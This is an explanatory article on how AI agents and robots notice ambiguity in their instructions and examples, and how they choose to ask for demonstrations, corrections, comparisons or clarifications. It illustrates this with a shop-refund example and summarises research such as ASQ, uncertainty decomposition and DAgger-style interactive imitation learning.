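# How an AI agent should ask for a better example when its instructions fall short

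## What an agent can ask for when instructions and examples are not enough

People give tasks to AI agents, such as a program that answers email or a robot arm in a kitchen, through instructions and examples. Often the instructions and examples together fit more than one task. Researchers call this task ambiguity, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) defines as the examples not uniquely identifying the task the user intends. The agent can then guess or ask for something more, such as another example, a change to a draft, a choice between two options or a plain answer. Much of the thinking about such requests comes from robotics, but it carries over to language models. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that these models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking informative questions. Here, the teacher is the person who gives the agent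 instructions and examples, and a request is anything the agent asks the teacher to supply.

### Two replies, four rules

Suppose a shop owner gives an assistant access to the shop's inbox, tells it to answer refund requests "the way I do", and pastes in two past replies. The first went to a customer who asked for €18 back for a chipped mug six days after delivery. The second went to a customer who asked for €25 back for a scarf after nine days. The owner refunded both in full.

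Perhaps the owner refunds everyone who asks. But the owner may instead care about the date, or the sum, or both, and the two replies fit all of these rules equally well. The rules part company only on other customers:

| Rule the owner might follow | €22, day 8 | €400, day 8 | €20, day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund everyone who asks | refund | refund | refund |
| Refund anyone who writes within 30 days | refund | refund | refuse |
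| Refund any sum under €100 | refund | refuse | refund |
| Refund sums under €100, within 30 days | refund | refuse | refuse |

Now the assistant asks for "another example", and the owner pastes in the reply to the €22 customer. All four rules predicted that reply. An agent that weighs the rules by Bayes' theorem multiplies each rule's probability by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change.

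Sena and Howard (2019) measure this in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Teaching *efficacy* is the share of the task that the learner can perform. In one of their experiments, it was the share of 140 starting points from which a robot arm could find its way through a small maze. Teaching *efficiency* is efficacy divided by the number of examples. If two replies equip the assistant for 60% of requests, efficiency is 0.30, and a third reply that adds nothing lowers it to 0.20. Sena and Howard call such a near-duplicate an "ambiguous demonstration", which is slightly confusing because the problem is redundancy.

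More examples help when they differ in ways that separate the possible rules. In an example from *Instruction Induction* (2022), the teacher picks out "The, too, hot" from the sentence "The coffee is too hot". The rule could be "words containing the letter T" or "words of three letters", and a second sentence containing "water" would show which. Five demonstrations were typically enough to identify the rule in that paper's tasks. In the shop, fifty replies about small, prompt requests would not be enough, because the requests are too alike.

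### Features, policies and reward functions

A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour or of the situation, such as the sum at stake, the days since delivery, the length of the reply, or, for a robot, the distance between the cup it carries and a laptop. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from available information to actions, and each row of the table above is one such function. A *reward function* scores behaviour according to what the teacher wants. Researchers commonly build it as a weighted sum of features, where each weight sets how much a feature matters and whether it raises or lowers the score.

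An agent can copy a policy from the examples, or it can infer a reward function from them and look for the behaviour that scores highest. A copied policy gives the agent little guidance when a request is unlike any of the examples. The agent can still use a reward function to score every candidate reply, but a wrong weight in the function will produce wrong scores.

To work back from what a teacher does to what the teacher wants, the agent needs some model of how the two connect. The usual one is the *noisily rational teacher*, who mostly, but not always, chooses the behaviour that scores higher by the teacher's own aims:

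P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over everything the teacher could have chosen gives a probability. The number β measures how reliably the teacher follows the score. If two replies' scores differ by one point, a teacher with β = 0 picks at random and so chooses the better reply half the time. The teacher chooses it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5, and the rate approaches 100% as β grows.

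*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula without assuming that shop owners compute exponentials. It assumes only that people settle for something good enough, so that on average their choice falls within some margin of the best. The formula is the distribution that meets this condition with the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β. The agent uses β to decide how much to read into a single answer. With a high β, one surprising reply from the owner is strong evidence about the rule, while with a low β it may be a slip.

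### Five kinds of request

Jeon and colleagues treat whatever a teacher supplies as a choice from a set of options. On this view, kinds of request differ in how much of that set the agent specifies in advance and how much it leaves to the teacher. The same kinds of request work for both text generators and robots. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) develops its taxonomy with a text generator and a household robot as parallel examples.

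In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs or writes all or part of a task in a situation the agent chooses. For example, the shop assistant picks a customer who wants €400 back and asks the owner to write the reply. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had a humanoid robot called Simon move its hand to an unusual starting position near a salad bowl and ask, "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" The agent can also do part of the task itself. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), an earlier paper on teaching a robot to pour, describes partial demonstrations, in which the robot begins the movement and the teacher finishes it. The shop assistant could likewise write the greeting and leave the decision to the owner. Because nobody lists the teacher's options in a demonstration, the agent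 can misread what the teacher leaves out. If the owner's reply doesn't offer store credit because the shop's software cannot issue it, an assistant unaware of this would wrongly conclude that the owner had decided against it.

A *correction* is the teacher's change to something the agent has done or proposed, so the agent provides the starting point. For example, the assistant drafts a full refund for the €400 customer, and the owner changes it to half. A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. Jeon and colleagues spread the push at one moment smoothly over the rest of the path to get the path the person presumably wanted. The agent learns at least that the changed version is better than the original, which is how *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction. The parts the teacher left unchanged are harder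 to interpret. An owner who changed the sum but not the greeting may like the greeting, or may not have looked at it.

In a *comparison*, which the literature calls a preference query, the agent presents two or more complete behaviours and the teacher only chooses between them. The assistant writes two replies to the customer who is 90 days late, one with a refund and one with a polite refusal, and asks which the owner would send. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot that is unsure how far to keep a mug of coffee from a person proposes two paths that differ only in that distance. A comparison gives information only about the features on which the options differ. In a simulated room used by Jeon and colleagues, two routes both reach the goal but one crosses a rug, so the person's choice reveals something about the rug and nothing about the goal.

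In a *label question*, the agent shows the teacher a single behaviour and asks whether it is right, and the teacher answers yes or no. The assistant might show its draft refusal to the late customer and ask, "Is this what you would send?" Simon tipped a cereal box too early and asked, "Can I pour cereal like this?" A yes is as good as a new demonstration. A no raises what Cakmak and Thomaz call a credit assignment problem, since only part of the behaviour may be wrong. The owner may object to the refusal itself, to its tone, or to a missing line about returns. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot perform a skill in small portions and ask after each whether it is correct so far.

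A *feature question* drops the particular behaviour altogether. The agent names one aspect of the task and asks whether or how it matters, as in "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" From the questions that people put to a human instructor, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish four forms, which in the shop would run as follows:

- Does the sum matter?
- Does the customer have to write within 30 days?
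- Can the refund be as large as €400?
- How late can a request be?

One answer to a feature question can settle many cases, and the people who taught the robot Simon judged feature questions the smartest of those it asked. But the teacher has to understand the feature. That is easy for "the sum" but hard for a robot's "orientation around the y-axis", so Cakmak and Thomaz propose that the robot show the feature by swinging back and forth between two values while holding everything else still.

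### Three ways an example falls short

What the agent should ask for depends on what is wrong with the examples it has. The owner's two replies are good, but they *cover the wrong cases*, because neither customer wanted much money or wrote late. Sena and Howard call the missing cases undemonstrated states and attribute them to teachers who overestimate what the learner has already learned. A robot has the same problem when an obstacle stands at the edge of the table and no demonstration goes near it.

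An example can also cover the right case and be *careless on some aspect*. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and so passes a laptop now closely, now at a distance. From these demonstrations the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy with other things. Merker and colleagues capture this by giving each feature its own β:

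P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β₁ × weight₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

Each β now stands for the teacher's care over one feature, and each weight for how much that feature matters to the teacher. Only their product enters the formula. If the product for the laptop is near zero, either the care or the importance may be near zero, and the agent can't tell which from more demonstrations by the same distracted person. In the shop, one reply opens with an apology and the other does not. The owner may be indifferent to apologies, or may have written the second reply between two phone calls. In the extreme case, the demonstration is wrong, as when a teacher forgets halfway through which object to pick up.

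Merker and colleagues let a low β stand for poor coverage as well as carelessness. This is reasonable for inferring weights, because in both cases the demonstrations carry almost no information about the feature. But an agent deciding what to ask needs to distinguish them, because poor coverage calls for a different case, while carelessness calls for a similar one in which the teacher pays attention to the neglected aspect. The examples also look different. The refund sums, which are poorly covered, barely vary between the two replies, whereas the cup's distance from the laptop, which the teacher neglected, varies widely.

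Finally, an example may show something the agent *cannot represent or copy*. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because cups should travel close to the table. The robot's candidate reward functions contain no feature for height above the table, so none of them explains the push well. The robot's estimate of β therefore falls for all of them at once, which is a sign that its list of features is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues concede that this sign can fail, because a wrong hypothesis may explain the push tolerably well and lead the robot to mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

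Copying is a separate difficulty. A human arm and a robot arm bend differently, and roboticists call the mapping between their motions the correspondence problem. *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022) notes that this problem disappears if the person moves the robot's own arm. The shop's assistant faces both difficulties. The owner may have refunded a late customer after recognising them as a regular, but the assistant has no record of regulars. Or the owner may have phoned the courier first, but the assistant has no phone. Ten more such replies would not help the assistant. It needs the owner to name the missing feature or demonstrate a method it can carry out itself.

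### From the gap to the answer

The agent therefore has to make a series of decisions, and it can get any of them wrong. It has to find the gap, which in the shop means noticing that the sum and the date are both open.

It then has to decide whether to ask. Language models often fail at this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguous questions to some extent but rarely ask for clarification. Stating an assumption and proceeding can also be reasonable. *How Specific Do I Need to Be* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes agents that do this from agents that ask and agents that show no sign of having noticed the problem. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot keeps a list of actions that might satisfy the instruction, plus a "none of the above" entry. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it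 asks a clarifying question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to step in and show it how. Interactive imitation learning, in which the teacher keeps supplying examples or corrections while the agent acts, has its own methods for timing such requests.

An agent that does ask must choose the kind of request, which Cakmak and Thomaz frame as a balance between what the answer would teach and how much effort it would take the teacher to give. The owner might answer "Does the sum matter?" in five seconds but need ten minutes to write a reply to the €400 customer. The agent must also choose the case, because a reply to the €400 customer can distinguish between rules that would all produce the same reply to the €22 customer. And it must word the request so that the owner can provide what it needs. If it asks "Could you send another example?", the owner may send a third small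 refund, so it would do better to ask: "Both replies concern small sums, so how would you answer this customer, who wants €400?"

Last, the agent has to interpret the answer. Suppose the owner refuses the €400. That rules out the first two rows of the table if the amount was the reason. If the item was also marked "final sale", the label may have been the reason, and the assistant has another gap in its instructions to identify.

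## Finding what the examples leave open

To ask a useful question, an agent must first work out which part of the task its examples leave open. This was easy with the refund requests, because there were only four rules and a table showed where their results differed. A robot arm has too many possible paths and reward functions to list, but it can measure how consistently the teacher handled each feature. A language-model agent may have no examples, only a sentence from the user, and has to judge whether that sentence is complete.

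### Why indifference and neglect look the same

In Merker and colleagues' formula, a feature affects the demonstrations only through the product of its weight and β, the care the teacher takes over that feature. If β is 0 for the laptop, weights of 50, 0 and −50 fit the demonstrations equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the laptop don't change.

Many existing methods avoid the problem by assuming that inconsistent behaviour is evidence of a low weight. A robot that learns this way keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

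Even an attentive observer cannot determine a person's aims from their actions alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the person's aims into actions, including biases and lapses. The paper proves that any pattern of actions is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because a planner can produce those actions regardless of the reward function.

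Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a person's aims. One very simple explanation is that people want exactly what they do, mistakes included. Another is that a person has the opposite aims and plans against them, which predicts the same actions and is hardly more complicated than the sensible account. Watching for longer can't help either, because the proof already assumes the observer knows all of the person's behaviour. The observer has to assume something about how people pursue their aims.

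Merker and colleagues assume that a person who has just heard "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" will pay attention to the laptop. If the distance still varies in the next demonstrations, the person is probably indifferent to it. If it becomes consistent, the person had neglected it before. The new demonstrations are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too, but the assumption that the person attends to what the agent just mentioned is much easier to believe than the usual one that the teacher was attending to everything all along.

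### From variance to a list of doubtful features

The method that Merker and colleagues built on this idea is called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, or ASQ. It relies on the tendency of people to hold a feature fairly steady when they attend to it and to let it drift when they don't. Here are five invented demonstrations of carrying a cup:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
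| Cup tilt (degrees) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Distance to laptop (cm) | 10 | 35 | 60 | 22 | 48 | 397 |

The robot starts from a list of candidate features written by a designer or proposed by a language model. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) then filters the list. Given the task description, it classifies each feature by whether a typical human would consider it necessary. It outputs 1 only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 if this is unclear. The filter removes features such as the distance to an apple on the table, which varies widely because nobody cares about it. Filtering also saves computation, because the robot will consider every subset of the remaining features, and four features have 16 subsets while eight have 256.

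For each remaining feature, the robot computes the variance across the demonstrations. The laptop distances average 35 cm. Their squared differences from that average add up to 1,588, and dividing by one less than the number of demonstrations gives a variance of 397. The same calculation for the tilt gives 0.3.

We can't conclude that the person neglected the laptop just because its variance is 397 and the tilt's is 0.3, since the first is in square centimetres and the second in square degrees. With the distances in metres, the laptop's variance would be 0.0397, which is less than the tilt's. Features also differ in how much they vary when people are careful. If some demonstrations have to start right beside the laptop, even an attentive person will produce a wide range of distances.

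The robot therefore needs an estimate of the variance to expect from teachers who attend to a feature and from teachers who don't. Merker and colleagues get these *reference distributions* by simulation. For every subset of the features, they simulate a teacher who attends to exactly that subset (β = 80 for the arm) and ignores the rest (β = 0), and generate 20 demonstrations. They then draw 10 demonstrations from each pool and compute the variances, repeating this 500 times. For any feature, such as the laptop, half of the pools come from teachers who attended to it and half from teachers who ignored it, so each feature gets two reference distributions. Both roughly follow a chi-squared curve, the usual shape for variances of small samples.

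Suppose that in the invented example the laptop variance averages 100 for teachers who attend to the laptop and 400 for those who ignore it, and that the tilt variance averages 0.4 for teachers who attend to tilt and 40 for those who ignore it. Using chi-squared curves for five demonstrations, a laptop variance of 397 is about 24 times as likely from a teacher who ignored the laptop as from one who attended to it. A tilt variance of 0.3 is over 2,000 times as likely from a teacher who attended to the tilt as from one who ignored it.

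For each possible set of neglected features, the robot multiplies these likelihoods together and by the set's prior probability, which comes from the language model's judgement of relevance. If all four sets start equally probable, "only the laptop" ends up with 96%, "nothing" with 4%, and the two sets that include tilt with less than 0.1% between them. The robot picks the most probable set and asks about the laptop.

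Now suppose the starting points vary so much that even attentive teachers average 350 for the laptop. The same five demonstrations then fit an attentive teacher and a neglectful one almost equally well, so the robot has no reason to single out the laptop.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes the features are independent once the robot knows which ones the teacher attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If the laptop sits right in front of a person, a teacher who carefully avoids the person will also keep a steady distance from the laptop, which can hide that the teacher never thought about the laptop.

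### Weighting the old and new demonstrations

After the robot names the laptop, the teacher gives a few more demonstrations. The robot should not pool these with the first five, because a teacher who is concentrating on the laptop may now tilt the cup by 4, 11 and 8 degrees, which would make tilt seem almost irrelevant in the combined data.

ASQ instead looks for one set of reward weights that explains both groups, but uses different values of β for each. In the original demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and in the new ones this is reversed. The robot therefore learns about each feature, such as tilt or the laptop, mainly from the demonstrations in which the teacher was watching it. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by trying several on simulated feedback set aside for this. In their user study,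 people did become less consistent on the features that the robot hadn't named, and their demonstrations improved the robot only with this weighting.

### What the simulations found

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup across a table. Four features mattered: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more that attended only to whatever the robot had named. Merker and colleagues then used the teacher's true reward function to score the 20 test paths that the learned reward function rated highest. They ran everything with five random seeds.

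They compared ASQ with two robots that guess. One names random features for each new demonstration, and the other picks random features at the start and keeps them. They also tested an "oracle" that always knows which features the teacher neglected, to find the best that such questions could achieve, and a version of ASQ without the separate weighting, to measure what the weighting adds. With one neglected feature, ASQ beat both guessing robots in all four cases and came close to the oracle. With two, it still had an advantage, but the size of that advantage depended on which two features were neglected.

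Merker and colleagues then added four irrelevant features, which made guessing harder: the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. In five random guesses, a robot has a 76% chance of naming the neglected feature at least once when there are four features, and a 49% chance when there are eight. ASQ, with the language model filtering the list, matched or beat the guessing robots in every combination.

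The simulations are set up in a way that favours the method. The simulated teacher behaves as the model assumes, either ignoring a feature completely or attending to it steadily, and the reference distributions come from the same kind of simulated teacher. A real teacher's attention may wander within a single demonstration. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, a robot that lists all four features and asks the teacher to be careful about each. Merker and colleagues argue that long lists overload people, which is plausible for eight features but less so for four.

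### When variance misleads

High variance may be harmless. When the simulated teacher ignored the height above the table, the robot's paths scored well from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights too. Asking about the table then gains little. Asking about the apology in the shop's replies also gains little if the owner is happy with or without one.

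An unnecessary question takes some of the teacher's time. ASQ also gives a low β to the earlier evidence on any feature it flags, so if the teacher had taught that feature well, the robot discards good information. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up by Merker and colleagues, uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons and shows the effect. A robot that wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, such as the table height, started out behind a robot with the correct diagnosis and stayed behind until the teacher's answers had replaced the discarded information.

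Low variance can also mislead. A variance test would classify the refund sum as well taught because it barely differs between the shop owner's two replies. Merker and colleagues mention that a feature may stay constant because the training situations never exercise it, but a test for high variance will not catch this. The agent could compare the range of its examples with the range of cases it expects. Examples with refunds of €18 to €25 would prepare it poorly for customers who want €400.

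The relevance filter has a different weakness, because it judges relevance by what would matter to a typical human and drops whatever is unclear. Suppose the shop owner always refunds people from the same village. A language model would reasonably judge a customer's address irrelevant to refunds, so the agent would never ask about it. ASQ also filters before it computes any variances, so it can't detect how consistently this owner treats the villagers.

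The follow-up makes the filter slightly less strict. The language model judges each feature 10 times, the majority decides, and a split vote pulls the feature's weight towards zero less strongly than a unanimous one. But all ten judgments are about typical people, so they give no information about this particular owner. Merker and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, in which the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations. This would help the shop owner only if the list included some features that the filter would drop.

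### When the feature isn't on the list

So far, the important feature has been on the agent's list. If it isn't, ASQ cannot flag it, and asking more questions can make the agent perform worse.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested this with 500 simulated people who gave different weights to three features: the robot's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. A learner that knew all three features did well. Mehta and Losey then removed one feature from its list, trying each in turn, and measured how far the robot's path fell short of the best one by the person's own standards. On average, that shortfall grew as the person answered more comparisons.

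The learner assumed that every answer was about the features it knew. If a person picks a path because it stays away from the ball, and that path also happens to run closer to the bowl, a robot with no feature for the ball concludes that the person prefers paths near the bowl. If avoiding the ball usually takes the arm towards the bowl, the next answer will seem to confirm the mistake. Corrections cause similar trouble. In another of their experiments, a robot that knew only about the distance to its goal interpreted every correction as being about that distance, even when the simulated person was trying to keep a cup upright.

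One option is to drop the fixed list of features. Mehta and Losey train three neural networks to score the robot's situation directly, so that whatever the person showed or chose scores higher than the alternatives. This learner did better than one that was given only two of the three features. It did worse than one that was given all three, because it had to learn them from a handful of answers.

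The person can also teach the missing feature separately. One method in the comparison requires 10 demonstrations of the feature alone before it learns the task, which is a lot of work for a task as simple as moving a cup.

A robot with a fixed list of features therefore needs some sign that the list is incomplete. One sign is the falling estimate of β that Bobu and colleagues describe. Another would be that the robot gets no better at predicting the teacher's answers as it collects more of them. In either case, the robot should ask what else matters instead of requesting another comparison between the features it already knows.

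### Uncertainty about the request and about the next step

A language-model agent usually has no list of features, and one sentence from a user has no variance. But the agent can produce several answers to the same request and see whether they differ. Answers can differ for several reasons, though. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) separates three, each with its own remedy. If the request is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look things up. If the differences come from randomness in how the model picks words, changing the sampling settings may be enough.

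Taparia and colleagues measure a question's ambiguity by having another model rephrase it in five ways, collecting an answer to each version and checking how many different meanings the answers have. For the largest model they tested, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the ambiguity score predicted errors on trivia questions fairly well. A wrong answer had a higher score than a right one about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On school mathematics problems the figure was only 33%, so the measure doesn't predict errors on every kind of task.

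Rephrasing a request is also a flawed test of whether it is complete. A paraphrase of "answer refund requests the way I do" is just as vague as the original, and a model that always guesses "refund everyone" will give the same answer to all five versions. An earlier method, described in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), handles this better. The model writes several clarified versions of the request and measures how much the answers depend on which one it uses. For the shop, these might be "refund any sum" and "refund only sums under €100". Both lead to the same reply to the customer who wants €22, but they lead to different replies to the one who wants €400, so the agent only needs to ask about the second customer.

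Generating several answers at every step takes too much time and compute for an agent that takes dozens of steps. It is faster to prompt the model for an estimate of its uncertainty as it works. Existing prompts of this kind produce a single confidence score, but a low score is hard to act on. An agent shopping for "a shirt" may be unsure because it found 40 similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a size, and it needs to ask the user only about the missing size.

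Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, splits the score in two. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its *request uncertainty*. A 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and rates its *action confidence*, or how likely that action is to bring it closer to finishing the task. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. The method uses one prompt and requires no training.

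Matsnev tested the prompt on two benchmarks in which half the tasks are deliberately incomplete. In the shopping benchmark, incomplete instructions leave out details such as colour and material and keep only the product type and price limit. In the household benchmark, they leave out the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". Five models attempted 100 tasks on each benchmark. The table gives their average accuracy in deciding whether to ask, along with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and rarely about complete ones. The last row shows roughly what an agent would score by asking every time.

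| Method | Shopping F1 | Shopping accuracy | Household F1 | Household accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, which the agent can look back on | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Splitting the score clearly works better than the single score. In the household tasks, it is also more accurate than constant asking. In the shop, however, its decisions were on average no better than chance. GLM-4.7 did well there, with 72% accuracy, but GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete instructions and, by a rough calculation from its scores, more than a quarter of the complete ones. This may be because "a shirt under $30" looks complete, since many products fit it, while a long list of attributes gives the agent more details that it may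 fail to find.

The results also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the average F1 on the household tasks from 0.68 to 0.50, and GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking.

The extra ratings also lowered the share of tasks completed, from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two across all of Matsnev's benchmarks and models. Matsnev attributes this to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request is complete and too little on the task. Some losses were much larger. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp completed 54% of the household tasks with the single score and 23% with the split one, and its decisions about when to ask also got slightly worse.

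## When to ask and when to carry on

Matsnev's threshold for asking doesn't depend on how much a mistake would cost. If the shop's assistant is equally unsure about a €20 refund and a €400 one, it may still be right to guess about the smaller refund and ask about the larger.

### Weighing the answer against the cost of asking

An agent should ask when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify the time and effort of asking. It can estimate the improvement by comparing the best it can do now with what it could do if it knew the answer.

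Suppose the customer wants €400 back after eight days, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would pay. A wrong refund would cost the owner €400, but a wrong refusal would cost only €20, because the owner can apologise the next day, pay the refund and add a small voucher.

| Assistant's reply | Loss if the owner would refund (70%) | Loss if the owner would refuse (30%) | Expected loss |
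|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | €0 | €400 | €120 |
| Refuse | €20 | €0 | €14 |

Without an answer, the assistant should refuse, even though the owner would probably have paid. Refusing loses €14 on average, so an answer is worth €14. If the question takes up €3 of the owner's time, the assistant should ask. For the €22 customer, an answer is worth nothing because it couldn't change the reply.

Irreversible actions change this calculation a great deal. The expected loss from refusing was small because the owner could undo it. Suppose instead that a refused customer never comes back, which costs the shop €150. The expected loss from refusing rises to €105, and so does the value of an answer, although the assistant is no less certain than before. Sometimes the agent can avoid this by taking a reversible step, such as saving the reply as a draft.

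An answer may also settle later cases. If ten customers a year ask for large refunds, one answer could prevent up to ten such losses, so the question may be worth asking even when today's refund alone wouldn't justify it.

The cost of asking includes the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, put the first two into a formula for a person who helps a robot:

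burden = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of times the person has to step in, L is the time lost switching to the robot and back, and I is the time spent helping each time. If the shop owner loses five minutes to each interruption and needs 30 seconds for each answer, four questions take 22 minutes when asked separately and seven when asked together. But saving up questions makes customers wait, and it isn't possible for a car in traffic.

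Agents rarely do the full calculation, because they don't know the probabilities and losses. They mostly rely on substitutes, such as how unfamiliar a situation is or how likely they are to fail.

### Why copying errors compound

A teacher who tries to avoid interruptions by giving all the demonstrations in advance gets poor results on tasks with many steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why and offer a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

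A car that has learned to copy a human driver might pick the wrong action 1% of the time in situations the driver got into. One bad turn of the wheel could take it close to the kerb. The driver never went there, so the car has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, and the car averages about 11 mistakes in a 50-step drive and about 37 in a 100-step drive. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

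In general, let ε be the learner's chance of making a mistake in a situation the teacher would encounter, and let T be the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss can then exceed the teacher's by as much as εT². The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that follow.

The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, on which most later work in interactive imitation learning builds:

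1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, retrain, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the car has examples of what to do near the kerb. In the early rounds, the teacher may choose some of the actions so the learner doesn't collect examples from situations only a beginner would get into.

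With DAgger, the learner's extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the situations that the learners reached during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If a driver can bring the car back from the kerb within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

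The guarantee applies to the best of the policies produced during training. It requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in line with uT, with many runs in each round, and the training loss to be strongly convex. The learner must also be able to match the teacher. If the driver checks a mirror that the car's camera can't see, ε will stay high however many questions the car asks.

The condition on u matters most for the decision to ask. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is about as large as T, and the bound is back to εT². DAgger teaches a learner to recover from its mistakes, which doesn't help if recovery is impossible, so the agent has to ask before it takes an irreversible action.

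### Letting the learner decide

In DAgger, the learner asks the teacher about every situation it reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this soon exhausts a human driver. It also produces poor answers, because people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them. Later methods therefore use the teacher's help only some of the time, and either the learner or the teacher decides when.

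Confidence-based autonomy, which Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, leaves most of these decisions to the learner. It acts on its own only if the situation passes two tests:

- **Familiarity.** The distance to the most similar example is less than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples.
- **Confidence.** The learner's confidence in its chosen action is above a threshold. To set the threshold, it looks at similar decisions it got wrong on examples held back from training and averages how confident it was in them.

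Otherwise, the learner pauses and asks for a demonstration. It keeps checking the situation while it waits, and if the uncertainty clears up by itself, it withdraws the request and carries on. The teacher can also correct any action the learner takes.

Chernova and Veloso tested this on a simulated highway, where the car had to weave through slower traffic. They compared it with four other ways of choosing demonstrations:

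| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one confidence threshold for all decisions | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner with separate thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

The learner was better than the teacher at judging which demonstrations it needed, but only the teacher's corrections removed the last collisions. The learner was confident when it made these mistakes, so it had no reason to ask for help.

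Corrections alone needed about 150 fewer demonstrations than the combined method, in which the learner requested many demonstrations of actions it would have got right anyway. But the car had 278 collisions during training with corrections alone and 188 with the combined method. In a simulator, where collisions do no damage, it makes sense to wait for mistakes and correct them. With a real car, avoiding 90 collisions is worth 150 extra demonstrations. The only teacher was one of the authors, so the exact numbers may not hold for other teachers.

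Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict when the learner will depart from what the teacher would do. If the predicted squared difference between their steering angles is above a threshold, the teacher drives, and the learner trains only on those situations. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger and drove more laps without crashing, although the teacher was a program rather than a person. Hoque and colleagues object that the size of the difference is a poor guide to danger, because a robot arm crossing empty space can stray far from the teacher's path without harm, while a small error can make a grasp fail.

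With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is too high. *Novelty* measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The robot trains several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and calculates the variance of the actions they propose. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, with later success counting for less. A robot can be in a familiar situation and still be at risk, for example when it has wedged a ring against the peg that the ring should slide over.

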